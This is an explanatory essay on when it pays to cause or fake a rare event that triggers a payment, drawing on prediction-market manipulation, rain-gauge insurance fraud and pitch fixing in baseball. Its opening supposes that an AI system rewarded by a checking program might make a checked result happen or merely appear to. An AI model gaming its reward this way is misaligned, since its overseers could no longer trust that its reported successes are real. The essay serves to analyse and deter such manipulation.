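# When it pays to cause a rare event: betting, insurance and rewards for AI agents

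## When causing an event pays better than waiting for it

Many payments depend on whether something happens. A bookmaker pays if a horse wins, an insurer pays if a house burns down, and an employer may pay a bonus if a project finishes on time. Similarly, people who train AI systems may reward a system for every answer that a checking program accepts. Usually whoever stands to collect can only wait, but sometimes they can make the event happen, or make it look as if it happened, and the payment then rewards them for doing so. Rare events deserve separate treatment because waiting for them is worth so little.

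In *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lsusr imagines a prediction market on whether Lsusr will publish a blog post tomorrow. Such a market trades event contracts, each of which pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A commenter gave an example in which the contract pays $100 if the post appears and sells for $1 because nobody expects a post. The blogger can buy a contract for $1, publish a post, and collect $100.

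Five quantities determine whether causing or faking the event is worthwhile. The base chance, p, is the probability that the event happens if nobody interferes, here about 1 in 100. The reward, R, is what the holder collects if the record shows that the event happened, here $100. The cost of the act, c, is the cost of making the event happen or appear to happen, excluding any punishment; for the blogger it is about an hour of writing. The detection chance, d, is the probability that somebody discovers the act. The penalty, F, is the punishment for a discovered act, in addition to losing the reward. If no rule forbids bloggers from betting on themselves, there is no violation to detect, so d and F are both zero.

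### The condition for acting

Someone who holds the contract and waits collects R with probability p, and so expects pR. Someone who acts makes the event certain but pays c. With probability 1 − d nobody finds out and the reward arrives. With probability d the reward is gone and the penalty falls due. Acting therefore pays better than waiting when

(1 − d)R − dF − c > pR.

For the blogger, the condition is 100 − c > 1, so writing the post makes sense if the hour is worth less than $99. The same comparison applies to a trader who can move the price on which a contract settles. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) states that manipulation pays when the gain on the position exceeds the cost of the trade needed to move the price.

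Collecting the terms in R gives (1 − d − p)R > c + dF. If d and p add up to 1 or more, no reward is large enough to make the act worthwhile, because either the event was likely anyway or discovery is. Otherwise, the act is worthwhile for any reward above (c + dF)/(1 − d − p). Suppose the act costs 100, the detection chance is 0.2 and the penalty is 5,000. The reward then has to exceed about 3,670 if the event had an even chance of happening anyway, but only about 1,390 if it had a 1% chance.

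The dF term comes from the economics of crime, which Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as a cost of $100. This calculation assumes that people care only about the average outcome. Someone who dreads prison or disgrace will want a bigger reward than the formula implies, and someone who enjoys the risk may accept a smaller one.

A recent American case provides figures for R and F. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that the former congressman George Santos traded a contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, while posting misleading messages about his plans to move the price. In July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates event contracts, made him give up $17,569.98 and pay a penalty of $17,500, and barred him from trading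 for three years. The money he gave up is the lost reward, R, and the penalty, F, was almost the same amount. If F equals R and the act costs nothing, the condition becomes d < (1 − p)/2. So, leaving the ban aside, anyone who can cause a rare event and has somewhat better than even odds of escaping notice still comes out ahead on average.

### Bets and fixed prizes

An event's rarity affects the gain from causing it far more with a bet than with a fixed prize. A sponsor who offers 10,000 for a feat pays the same amount whether the feat is easy or hard. If forcing the result costs nothing and carries no risk of discovery, the expected gain is (1 − p)R, where p is the probability that the result would have happened anyway and R is the prize. That gain is 5,000 at p = 0.5 and 9,900 at p = 0.01, and it can never exceed 10,000.

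With a bet, the payout grows as the event gets rarer. At fair odds, a stake of s on an event with probability p returns s/p if the event happens, so a bettor who waits gets back s on average. A bettor who forces the event collects s/p for certain, a gain of s/p − s, or s(1 − p)/p.

| Base chance p | Gain from forcing a bet of 100 | Gain from forcing a prize of 10,000 | What an honest entrant can expect from the prize |
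|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 999,900 | 9,999 | 1 |

A penalty that deters someone from forcing the event in an even-money bet may therefore do little to deter them in a long shot. If the detection chance is one half and the penalty is 1,000, forcing the event on a stake of 100 at even odds loses 400 on average before costs. With the same stake, detection chance and penalty, forcing an event with a base chance of 1% gains 4,500 on average.

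Rarity causes a different problem for prizes, as the last column of the table shows. If an honest attempt costs 200 in time and materials, people will make one when their expected winnings are 5,000 but not when they are 100. Someone who can fake the result for the same 200 still makes a profit of 9,800 in either case. A sponsor who makes a prize harder to win without raising it will therefore lose honest entrants first.

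This all assumes the act makes the event certain. Many acts only make it more likely, and then betting on a long shot gains far less. If an act doubles the odds, a stake of 100 gains 33 on average when the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, and 98 when they go from 1:99 to 2:99. Only someone with close to full control over the event can expect to gain the thousands shown in the table.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed what happens when everyone in a market can slightly change the odds of the event they are betting on. Outcome manipulation means changing the event on which a payment depends, or the record of it, and to their knowledge theirs was the first formal analysis of it in prediction markets. In their model, employees bet on whether a company project will finish on time, and each can help or hinder the project at a cost that rises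 faster the harder they push. Employees with a net bet on success help the project, and those with a net bet against it hinder it. Much of this effort cancels out and is wasted, but not all of it. In the model, when two equally cautious traders disagree, opening a market on an event priced below one half makes that event somewhat more likely. This happens because a push of a given strength changes a probability most when that probability is near one half. For an unlikely event, the optimist's estimate is nearer one half, so the optimist has more reason to push.

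Long shots also tend to be overpriced, which reduces the gain from causing one to happen. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that buyers of contracts under 10 cents on Kalshi, a large American platform, lost over 60% of their money. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) put the loss on Kalshi's rival Polymarket at about 19%, though that figure depends on how the paper groups contracts, and sports contracts showed no similar loss. At Kalshi's rate of loss, a winning stake of 100 on a true 1% chance would collect about 4,000, instead of the 10,000 it would collect at a fair price.

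### How much there is to win

A bettor can gain 9,900 only if somebody on the other side of the bet loses it. In a market, buying pushes the price up, and the cheap offers run out. Lsusr's post uses this limit to distinguish markets that forecast from markets that don't. Suppose Lsusr would change the outcome for $500. If the market's liquidity (roughly, how much one can buy without moving the price much) is below $500, nobody can profit from changing the outcome, and the price works as a forecast. If it is above $500, somebody can, whether Lsusr or a trader who buys contracts and pays Lsusr a fee.

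The most anyone can make by forcing an event is the payout minus the price, summed over all the contracts on offer. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce an order book from May 2025 for a contract on US inflation, with $33.60 worth of contracts available at 32 cents and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. No trader there could set the inflation figure, but a trader who controlled the outcome of a contract with the same depth could have spent about $3,370 and made a profit of about $6,840 before fees. Further contracts would have cost more. Amounts of this size were fairly typical of the time. In their data, which run to April 2025, the median contract attracted $8,982 in total stakes on both sides, though the busiest tenth averaged over $500,000.

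These limits have since loosened. Combined monthly volume at Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to figures cited by Dai and colleagues. Even a thin market can pay well. Macey and Enriques describe a bet that Nicolás Maduro would be out of power in Venezuela by the end of January 2026, which made about $485,000 on $38,533 at an average price of 7.4 cents, apparently without moving the price much. The bettor was suspected of having inside knowledge, but someone with control over the event could have taken the same offers.

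Bookmakers can limit the profit from causing an event by capping the stake. After the Super Bowl in February 2021, a man who had run onto the field said he had bet $50,000, at odds of 7.5 to 1, that someone would do so. Snopes, in *Did a Super Bowl ‘Streaker’ Win $374K on Prop Bet?*, found little evidence for the story. The bookmaker, Bovada, told the television station 10 Tampa Bay that it had capped the bet at $1,000. A winning bet of that size makes a profit of $7,500, which has to make up for a trespassing charge and the risk that the bookmaker voids the bet. Front Office Sports, in *Offshore Sportsbook Voids Bets Linked to Super Bowl Streaker*, reported that Bovada was voiding the bets of people it had identified as knowing about the plan.

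A trader may also sell the contract instead of causing the event. In the comments on Lsusr's post, one commenter extended the example of the $1 contract. Other people notice the buying, guess that the blogger intends to post, and bid the price up to $99. Posting would now earn the blogger $99, but selling earns $98 immediately, without any writing, and removes the reason to post. On this view, such a market rewards people only for making unlikely events "maybe happen". Another commenter had argued that the blogger's buying simply made the price more accurate, but conceded after seeing this example. The option to sell means fewer people will go through with the act, but whoever bought at $99 loses that money if the blogger never posts.

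People apparently seldom commit sabotage for profit in markets with large sums at stake. The economist Robin Hanson, in his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), looked for traders who had sabotaged something to profit from its fall. The closest case he found was a PaineWebber employee who spent $20,000 on options that would pay if the share price dropped and then, in 2002, set off a logic bomb in a thousand of the company's computers. The bomb caused $3 million in damage, but the share price did not fall, and investigators soon caught him. *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a later post on Hanson's blog, similarly concludes that success seems to require someone who trades with their own money, does the harm personally, and feels safe from detection.

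Hanson's explanation is that people with the skill to do damage and people with the capital to profit from it cannot find each other without risking exposure. That fits the condition above, since c and d are both high for a large company's shares, but it is much less reassuring about small events. Hanson expected more trouble if markets covered things that individuals can influence directly, such as whether one project meets its deadline, and many contracts offered in 2026 cover far smaller events than that.

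### What a rare success reveals

The less likely a success is by chance, the more likely it is that somebody forced it when it does happen. If a million people each try for a success of their own, and one in a thousand can force it and does, there are 1,000 forced successes. With a base chance of one half, everyone else has about 499,500 honest successes, and the forced ones are 0.2% of the total. With a base chance of 0.01, there are 9,990 honest successes and the forced share is 9%. At 0.0001, there are about 100 honest successes, and 91% of all successes are forced.

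In general, if a fraction m of participants force the event and the rest succeed with probability p, the chance that a given success was forced is

m/(m + (1 − m)p).

The number of cheats is the same in all three cases, but the number of honest successes changes. Forced and honest successes are about equally common when p is about equal to m, so even a very honest population produces mostly forced successes once the feat is rare enough. The formula also covers a one-time event, such as a resignation. In that case m is the probability that somebody both able and willing to force the event has bet on it.

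The weak point in the calculation is m, which is usually a guess and depends on the reward. People force events when the condition for acting holds, and for a bet the gain rises steeply as p falls. A calculation that keeps m at one in a thousand for every value of p therefore probably understates the share of winning long shots that were forced.

A forced share of 9% is not enough to convict any one winner, since ten out of eleven such winners are honest. Telling the two kinds apart takes other evidence, which bets often leave. Macey and Enriques point to the new account that takes a six-figure position in a ten-cent contract days before an unannounced event. The online essay *What are prediction markets?* describes how the basketball player Jontay Porter left a game early, claiming an injury, so that he would finish with fewer than 4.5 rebounds, a result on which he and his associates had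 bet heavily. A low rebound count was not rare, but the volume of bets exposed the scheme. A larger stake therefore raises R but also tends to raise d.

### Causing, falsifying and knowing

A person can win a bet improperly by causing the event, falsifying the record of it, or knowing about it in advance. Only the first two count as outcome manipulation.

Causing an event can take only a few seconds. In October 2025 the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People had bet about $84,000 on those words, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Macey and Enriques note that the danger grows as a contract gets narrower. One player would struggle to control a team's record over a whole season but may be able to decide the first penalty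 alone.

Falsifying changes what the settlement source shows without changing the event itself. The settlement source is the instrument, person or record that decides whether a bet or policy pays, such as the single thermometer that decided certain bets on the temperature in Paris. The effort needed to falsify it depends little on how rare the event is. No one can produce a real heatwave, but warming a sensor takes much the same effort whether the target temperature is likely or extremely unusual. For very rare events, falsifying the source will often be easier than causing the event.

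Knowing about an event in advance changes neither the event nor the record of it. Macey and Enriques describe a Google engineer who, prosecutors allege, looked up the company's unpublished search rankings and made about $1.2 million by trading on them. He could not alter the rankings. He profited because the price did not yet reflect them, and his alleged wrong was to his employer, who owned the information. This kind of trading makes prices more accurate. The contract on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from about 2% to above 70% in the hours before the announcement, and Macey and Enriques think the market worked as it should, even if the committee had failed to keep the result secret. When a trader can influence the event, they write, her advantage comes from her ability to act rather than from her knowledge. They would leave lawful informed traders alone and keep contracts that invite manipulation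 off the exchanges.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a trader is predicting an event or influencing it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer, who may know better than the public how a vote will go and may also be able to sway it. An accurate price does not settle the question, because the price can also be accurate when a trader controls the outcome. A commenter on Lsusr's post joked that the market works very well once the blogger starts trading, since everyone can then be certain of the result.

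### Moral hazard

Economists use the broader term moral hazard for the change in a person's conduct that comes from being paid or protected if something happens. It need not involve fraud, or even a decision. For example, an uninsured owner of a house worth 200,000 has good reason to spend 100 a year on a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of a fire by one in a thousand, because it saves 200 a year on average. An owner with full insurance saves nothing by taking the precaution and may well not bother. If the policy paid twice the value of the house, an arrangement that Macey and Enriques mention as one the law does not allow, a fire would leave the owner 200,000 better off. Carelessness would then be profitable, and so would arson if the owner could stage it cheaply enough and without much risk of discovery.

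The R in the condition for acting is therefore the payment minus whatever the person who receives it loses from the event. In an example from Hanson's chapter, an employee will gain $200 worth of professional reputation if a project finishes on time. She can also buy contracts that pay $100 each if it misses the deadline. With one contract, she is still $100 better off if the project finishes on time. With two, she gains the same amount either way, and with three, she is $100 better off if it is late.

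## Payouts decided by one reading: a thermometer, rain gauges and a bitcoin price

Falsifying the reading that decides a payout is about as hard whether the event is rare or common, so it can tempt people at almost any odds. The odds varied widely in three recent cases. Bets on the temperature in Paris won at odds below 1%, farmers in Colorado faked fairly ordinary dry spells, and traders apparently pushed the price that settles five-minute bitcoin contracts, which start at close to even odds.

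### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket lists daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 their payouts depended on the reading from one automated station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the French weather service Météo-France. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April the reading jumped by 4°C and 5°C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), and each jump set the day's high. On the 15th the reading reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis by the French firm Bubblemaps that found no such spike at any other station in the area.

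Someone held a cheap winning bet on both evenings. On 6 April an account staked less than $30 on a high of 21°C, at implied odds of 0.2%, and made $13,990, according to MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging*. On 15 April a trader staked $119 and made a $21,398 profit. Reports differ on the exact terms of the second bet. Insurance Journal describes it as a bet that 18°C would not be the day's high, which fits the price. A higher reading was unlikely largely because it was already evening, and the air was cooling after a high of 18.8°C. The 18°C outcome must have looked nearly settled, so betting against it cost about half a cent per dollar of payout.

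The second bet can go straight into the condition for acting. The contracts paid out $21,517 in all, the stake plus the profit, so that is R. The average price was about 0.55 cents, and if that was also the true base chance, waiting was worth $119. Nobody has established what the act cost, if there was one. Traders online guessed at a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, so suppose that c was $200 with the trip to the airport. Acting then pays better than waiting when

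(1 − d) × 21,517 − dF − 200 > 119.

With no penalty, this holds for any chance of detection below about 98%. A penalty equivalent to a $20,000 loss for the trader lowers the limit to about 51%, and one equivalent to a $100,000 loss lowers it to about 17%.

Detection here has to mean connecting an odd reading to a person in time to stop the payment, so d can be low even for a spike that is almost certain to attract attention. Weather enthusiasts quickly noticed this one, and so did the meteorologist Ruben Hallali, who watches the station because his firm certifies insurance policies for clients there. The traders seem to have collected anyway. France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, says in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that the case revealed Polymarket had no system for identifying its French and European users.

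Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. In a statement to DL News, it cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and passed it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime. In July the regulator wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked". Prosecutors do not appear to have announced an arrest or a charge since then, and nobody has publicly shown that the winning traders went near the thermometer.

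The evidence that somebody interfered with the station seems strong. Neighbouring stations recorded nothing unusual. The long odds on the winning bet are weaker evidence, because people buy a great many half-cent contracts and some of those win honestly. The evidence about who did it is circumstantial. The trader's winning stake on 15 April was 20 times their usual one, and the account disappeared after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

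The condition for acting also leaves out harm to other people, which isn't part of the trader's c. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for takeoffs and landings, and Hallali warned that an error could be dangerous.

People were tampering with weather bets long before Polymarket, as the historian Jamie Pietruska describes in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*. In 1871 the *New York Times* complained of speculators who stopped up the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperature, and some altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers. The Weather Bureau responded by asking newspapers to refuse any report with erasures on it. A cheat can tamper with whichever step between the instrument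 and the published number is easiest. One newspaper saw "no opportunity for cheating" in nineteenth-century India's monsoon betting, because everyone could see whether it had rained.

### Rain gauges in Colorado

Hallali's firm certifies parametric policies, which pay when a measurement meets a stated condition, without proof of loss. American farmers and ranchers can buy federally funded drought insurance of this kind, which pays when an area records less rain than usual.

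Suppose a policy covers crops worth 100,000 and pays in proportion to the shortfall once recorded rainfall drops below 90% of normal. If the gauges record 45% of normal, which is half the threshold, the farmer receives half the insured value, or 50,000. She receives this even if a local storm saved her own crops, but she gets nothing if her field stays dry while the gauges record normal rain.

This arrangement solves the problem of the careless policyholder. Suppose a farmer could save crops worth 10,000 by spending 2,000 on extra work. With ordinary insurance on her own harvest, she has no more reason to bother than the fully insured homeowner had. Under the index policy, she receives the same payment whether or not she does the work, so she does it and keeps the crops. The insurer also doesn't need to send anyone to inspect the field.

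But under an index policy, a false reading pays as much as a real drought. Someone who wants to cheat on ordinary crop insurance has to ruin a crop, or pretend to, and may have to convince an inspector. To cheat on an index policy, the same person has to tamper with a gauge, which may stand unattended on someone else's land. Blocking the gauge takes the same effort however much insurance depends on it, so the temptation grows with every acre covered.

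Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, of Springfield in southeastern Colorado, tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado, describes their methods. Esch covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, or detached the bucket that collects the rain and tipped it over. Jagers usually laid the blade of a disc plough over a gauge in the town of Lamar. Some of the gauges belonged to the federal weather agency. Both men pleaded guilty. Esch was sentenced to two months in prison and Jagers to six, and together they had to pay $3.1 million in restitution. They also agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims. In the settlement they admitted only what was in their guilty pleas, so the wider civil claims remain allegations.

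If the restitution roughly matches what the false readings earned, R was about $3.1 million and the financial part of F was about $3.5 million. If we ignore the prison terms and the trivial cost of tampering, and assume the gauges had a 30% chance of showing a dry spell anyway, cheating pays on average whenever the chance of detection is below about one third.

A whistleblower, who has since died, brought a civil suit in 2020, three years after the gauge tampering ended, and the estate will receive about $500,000 of the recovery. The readings evidently did not raise an alarm in time to stop the payments, since a blocked gauge looks much like a dry month. Faking a common event earns less each time than faking a rare one, but it can go on for a year. The Paris spike was worth more per dollar staked because it was so unlikely, and it attracted attention within days for the same reason.

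### Five-minute bitcoin contracts

Anyone with enough money can move the price of bitcoin for a few seconds. Polymarket's five-minute contract, launched on 12 February 2026, pays $1 if bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. Until August 2026, the result depended on a single price at the closing instant. A trader who held the contract could therefore buy or sell bitcoin just before the close to push its price above or below the starting price.

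Dai and colleagues model this with a manipulator who doesn't know which way bitcoin's price will move. She buys a contract that pays if the price rises, then watches one ordinary order arrive in the spot market, where bitcoin itself trades. If the order is a purchase, the price is high enough for her contract to pay, and she does nothing. If it is a sale, her contract is about to lose, and she can buy bitcoin in the last moments to try to raise the price enough for it to pay. This costs her money because dealers charge late buyers more, in case those buyers know something the dealers don't.

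The more often a manipulator pushes the settlement price, the less she gains each time. Suppose that informed traders place half of the ordinary orders, that one such order shifts the dealers' estimate of the asset's value by 20 cents, and that noise of up to 10 cents either way affects the settlement price. If manipulators are extremely rare, a push costs her 20 cents and turns a certain loss into an even chance of a dollar, for an average gain of 30 cents. If she makes 5% of contract purchases, dealers give less weight to late buying, so a push moves the price less. Its chance of success falls to 38% and its cost to about 18 cents, leaving an average gain of about 20 cents. Her gain per push falls to zero at 18% of purchases, and her total profit is greatest at about 9%.

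Ordinary buyers lose even if they never meet her. In the 5% case, they pay 50 cents for a contract worth about 48, because dealers half-ignore late purchases of bitcoin, including those that reflect real news of a rise. Buyers of the opposite contract are at the same disadvantage. The bitcoin price also becomes less informative, but trading gets easier because dealers worry less about a late order that is probably just an attempt to move the price.

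#### What happened in the last ten seconds

The study covers 16,073 contracts up to 8 April 2026, along with trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. In the median five minutes, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. Although the Binance market was much larger, a brief burst of trading there could be enough to change the payout, because the median price change over the whole five minutes was under 0.07%.

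Such bursts appeared as soon as the contract launched. The imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds, measured against the rest of the same five minutes, rose by about 50% compared with the months before any such contracts existed. About a tenth of the last-second price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas none had reversed before. When the contract was still close to even odds ten seconds before the end, the imbalance rose about 3.9 times as much as in other contracts, and a quarter of the price movement reversed. Real news about bitcoin would have moved the price for longer.

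The researchers then classified as manipulated the tenth of contracts with the most lopsided trading in the final ten seconds. These 1,613 contracts fell disproportionately at night and on weekends, when trading was thin and moving the price cost less. In the closest contests, the underdog won 65% of the time after a burst of trading against the favoured side, compared with 41% normally. When the market gave one side at least a 90% chance, the underdog won 34% of the time after such a burst, compared with 1% normally.

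So moving a price slightly near a threshold can make money even when the outcome isn't rare. These contracts all start at roughly even odds, but only about 6% are still near even in the last ten seconds, and the returns were better on the others. A $100 bet on an underdog priced at 41 cents, with a 65% chance of winning, returns $159 on average. The same bet at 10 cents, with a 34% chance of winning, returns $340. These figures leave out fees and the cost of moving the price, but they agree with the earlier arithmetic on bets, in which the same control over an outcome is worth more at long odds.

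The win rates do not prove intent, because a large late order tends to flip a contract that is close to even, whatever the order's purpose. The reversal and the timing of the launch are better evidence because ordinary trading does not easily explain them. An innocent explanation is that dealers who had sold contracts might have bought bitcoin to hedge their risk. Dai and colleagues answer that a dealer has almost no risk left to hedge once a contract is nearly decided, yet bursts of buying often overturned those contracts. They add that dealers' exposure built up over the five minutes, while the buying came all at once at the end. The first point seems stronger to me, though it does not cover the contracts that were still close to even.

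#### The 821 wallets

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could add up each wallet's profits. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 on them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met both conditions. Together they made $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts and roughly broke even on the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million on the manipulated contracts, and dealers lost the remaining $0.6 million.

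This rule selects people for having won, so some of the 821 may have just been lucky. Lucky traders would also make money in the contracts used to select them and roughly break even elsewhere, so that pattern does not distinguish them from manipulators. The rule also misses manipulators who failed. A fairer test would choose the wallets from half of the manipulated contracts and measure their profits in the other half. Without such a test, the $8.2 million is better read as the winnings of a suspicious group than as the proceeds of manipulation.

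In July, Heid (2026) reported in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* that the practice had shifted a much smaller sum, about $1.28 million, from ordinary to more sophisticated traders. Yu's university, SMU in Singapore, repeats the figure. Both figures cover about 16,000 contracts over two months, so a longer sample cannot explain the gap. The researchers first posted the paper on 30 June, and the $8.2 million comes from the version of 23 November. The smaller figure may reflect an earlier way of choosing the wallets or the contracts, but that is a guess. It would be a mistake to treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

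### Making the reading harder to falsify

On 14 August 2026, Polymarket began settling its five-minute bitcoin contract on the average price over 60 seconds, both at the start and at the end. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. To shift it by 0.03%, a trader has to either move bitcoin by 0.18% for those ten seconds or hold the price 0.03% away from its natural level for the whole minute while others trade against the distortion. A 0.18% move is nearly three times the median change over five minutes.

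Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days after it. The table shows how often the underdog won in ordinary contracts and in those with a large late burst in its favour.

| Market's chance for the favoured side | Before: ordinary | Before: burst for underdog | After: ordinary | After: burst for underdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40% | 66% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 32% | 59% | 33% | 16% |
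| 70–80% | 19% | 49% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 10% | 49% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 0.7% | 27% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Late bursts stopped helping the underdog. In the closest contests they were followed by fewer wins than usual, which is odd and may partly reflect small numbers. The same selection rule, applied to the period before the change, identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million on manipulated contracts. After the change, those wallets made $8,000 on such contracts. Wallets that had won by luck would have done worse in the second period anyway, so the drop in profits exaggerates the effect of the change. But the extra order flow in near-even contracts and the price reversal also disappeared, and luck explains neither. The researchers found little evidence that manipulators had spread their trades over the full minute.

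Longer contracts may also help, because the price has more time to move away from its starting point and fewer contracts end close enough for a push to change the result. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled by the same rule as the five-minute one, but late order flow rose by about 7% instead of 50%, with no reversal. That difference is larger than I would expect from length alone, since if bitcoin moves roughly at random, tripling the time should make a finish within a given distance of the start only about 40% less common. The fifteen-minute figures also come from an earlier period, before the five-minute contract existed, so part of the difference may be that fewer people were trying to push the price.

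Both remedies apply only partly to the weather. The highest temperature of the day is about the worst possible statistic for resisting a short spike, because a single false reading can determine it. If the Paris contracts had settled on the 24-hour average instead, half an hour of readings 5°C too high would have raised it by only about 0.1°C, enough to matter only if the average was already very close to a threshold. Averaging over a longer period helps against someone who can distort readings only briefly, so it would have helped much less in Colorado, where the men interfered with gauges over the course of a year.

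Using several instruments is the obvious defence against a lasting distortion. If the middle reading of three thermometers decides the bet, a cheat has to heat two of them. Heating a second one with a hairdryer costs little more, but it adds considerable risk. If each visit has an independent 30% chance of discovery, the chance of being discovered over two visits is 51%. A reading that differs from those at nearby stations can also trigger a check before anyone gets paid. Polymarket responded to the Paris spikes by switching on 19 April to a station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city, so its bets still depended on a single thermometer.

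Several sources help only if a cheat has to corrupt them separately. The bitcoin contracts already used a price that combined many exchanges and took middle values at two stages, but this did not protect them. When someone pushes the price on the largest exchange, traders who profit from price gaps bring the other exchanges into line within moments. Thermometers are not linked in this way, so warming one at Charles de Gaulle does not affect the one at Le Bourget. Rain gauges are also separate, but Esch tampered with several of them. Adding more distant gauges would make the average a poorer measure of the rain on any one farm, so honest farmers with ruined crops would more often receive nothing.

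## Baseball: bets on a single pitch

When a pitcher misses the strike zone on purpose, the official record of the miss is correct, and the bookmaker pays anyone who bet on it. On 7 December 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Emmanuel Clase, a star pitcher for the Cleveland Guardians, of conspiring with gamblers to arrange such pitches. The jury convicted his teammate Luis Ortiz only of conspiring to launder money and acquitted him of three other conspiracy charges, according to News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). Any claim that Ortiz fixed a pitch therefore remains an allegation.

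A pitch outside the strike zone counts as a "ball" if the batter doesn't swing at it, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. American bookmakers take bets on whether a single pitch will be a ball or a strike, and on how fast it will be.

### The pitches and the money

Clase was a relief pitcher who typically came in for one late inning. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), starting in May 2023 he agreed with a bettor on particular pitches, usually the first he would throw, and the bettor and his associates then placed over a hundred bets. The table lists the pitches that prosecutors described individually. In it, "ball" includes a pitch that hits the batter.

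| Date | Pitcher | Bet | Alleged result for the bettors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Clase | Faster than 94.95 mph | Won $27,000 |
| 3 June 2023 | Clase | Ball, slower than 94.95 mph | Won $38,000 |
| 7 June 2023 | Clase | Ball, slower than 94.95 mph | Won $58,000 |
| 12 April 2025 | Clase | Ball, slower than 98.45 mph | Won $15,000 |
| 26 April 2025 | Clase | Slower than 97.95 mph | Won $11,000 |
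| 11 May 2025 | Clase | Ball | Won $11,000 |
| 13 May 2025 | Clase | Ball, slower than 99.45 mph | Won $3,500 |
| 17 May 2025 | Clase | Ball, slower than 97.95 mph | Won $10,000 |
| 28 May 2025 | Clase | Ball | Lost about $4,000 |
| 15 June 2025 | Ortiz | Ball | Staked $13,000, collected $26,000 |
| 27 June 2025 | Ortiz | Ball | Staked $18,000, collected $37,000 |

Prosecutors say bettors won at least $400,000 on Clase's pitches and at least $60,000 on Ortiz's. The Ortiz figure evidently includes the returned stakes, since the two payouts on his pitches total $63,000, of which only $32,000 was profit. If prosecutors counted the Clase winnings the same way, the bettors' profit on his pitches was also well below the stated figure.

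A superseding indictment in February 2026 added two defendants, including a bettor named Robinson Vasquez, but no new charges against the pitchers, according to the trial judge's *Memorandum and Order* (Matsumoto, 2026). CBS Sports' *Guardians closer Emmanuel Clase participated in rigged pitch scheme during playoff game* counts 15 alleged Clase pitches in the indictment, including one from a 2024 playoff game, and at least three more that he allegedly planned but never threw because he didn't get into the game. By the trial, prosecutors were relying on 18 pitches by Clase and two by Ortiz. An earlier court filing had alleged that at least 48 games were involved, according to Sports Illustrated. The jury convicted Clase of conspiracy, but that does not establish that he fixed every pitch on any of these lists.

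The defence said that a conman was behind the bets and that Clase had not known about them. Prosecutors took "roosters" in his messages to be code for pitches, but his lawyers said the messages were about cockfighting, which is legal in the Dominican Republic. Ortiz's lawyer told jurors that none of the 20,000 exhibits showed him communicating with a bettor.

Prosecutors alleged that Clase began asking for payments in April 2025 and that he sometimes provided money for the bets himself, including $15,000 in cash on 27 June. Ortiz allegedly received $5,000 for his first pitch and $7,000 for his second, and Clase allegedly received the same amounts for arranging them.

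For the bettors, these bribes are the cost of the act, c. On 15 June they stood to collect $26,000 and allegedly paid $10,000 in bribes. The bet paid even money, so the base chance was about one half and the same bets without any arrangement were worth about $13,000. Arranging the pitch paid better when

(1 − d) × 26,000 − dF − 10,000 > 13,000.

Even with no penalty, this requires the chance of detection to be below about 11.5%. An even-money bet leaves little money for a bribe, and the two pitchers allegedly took three quarters of the profit on the June bets.

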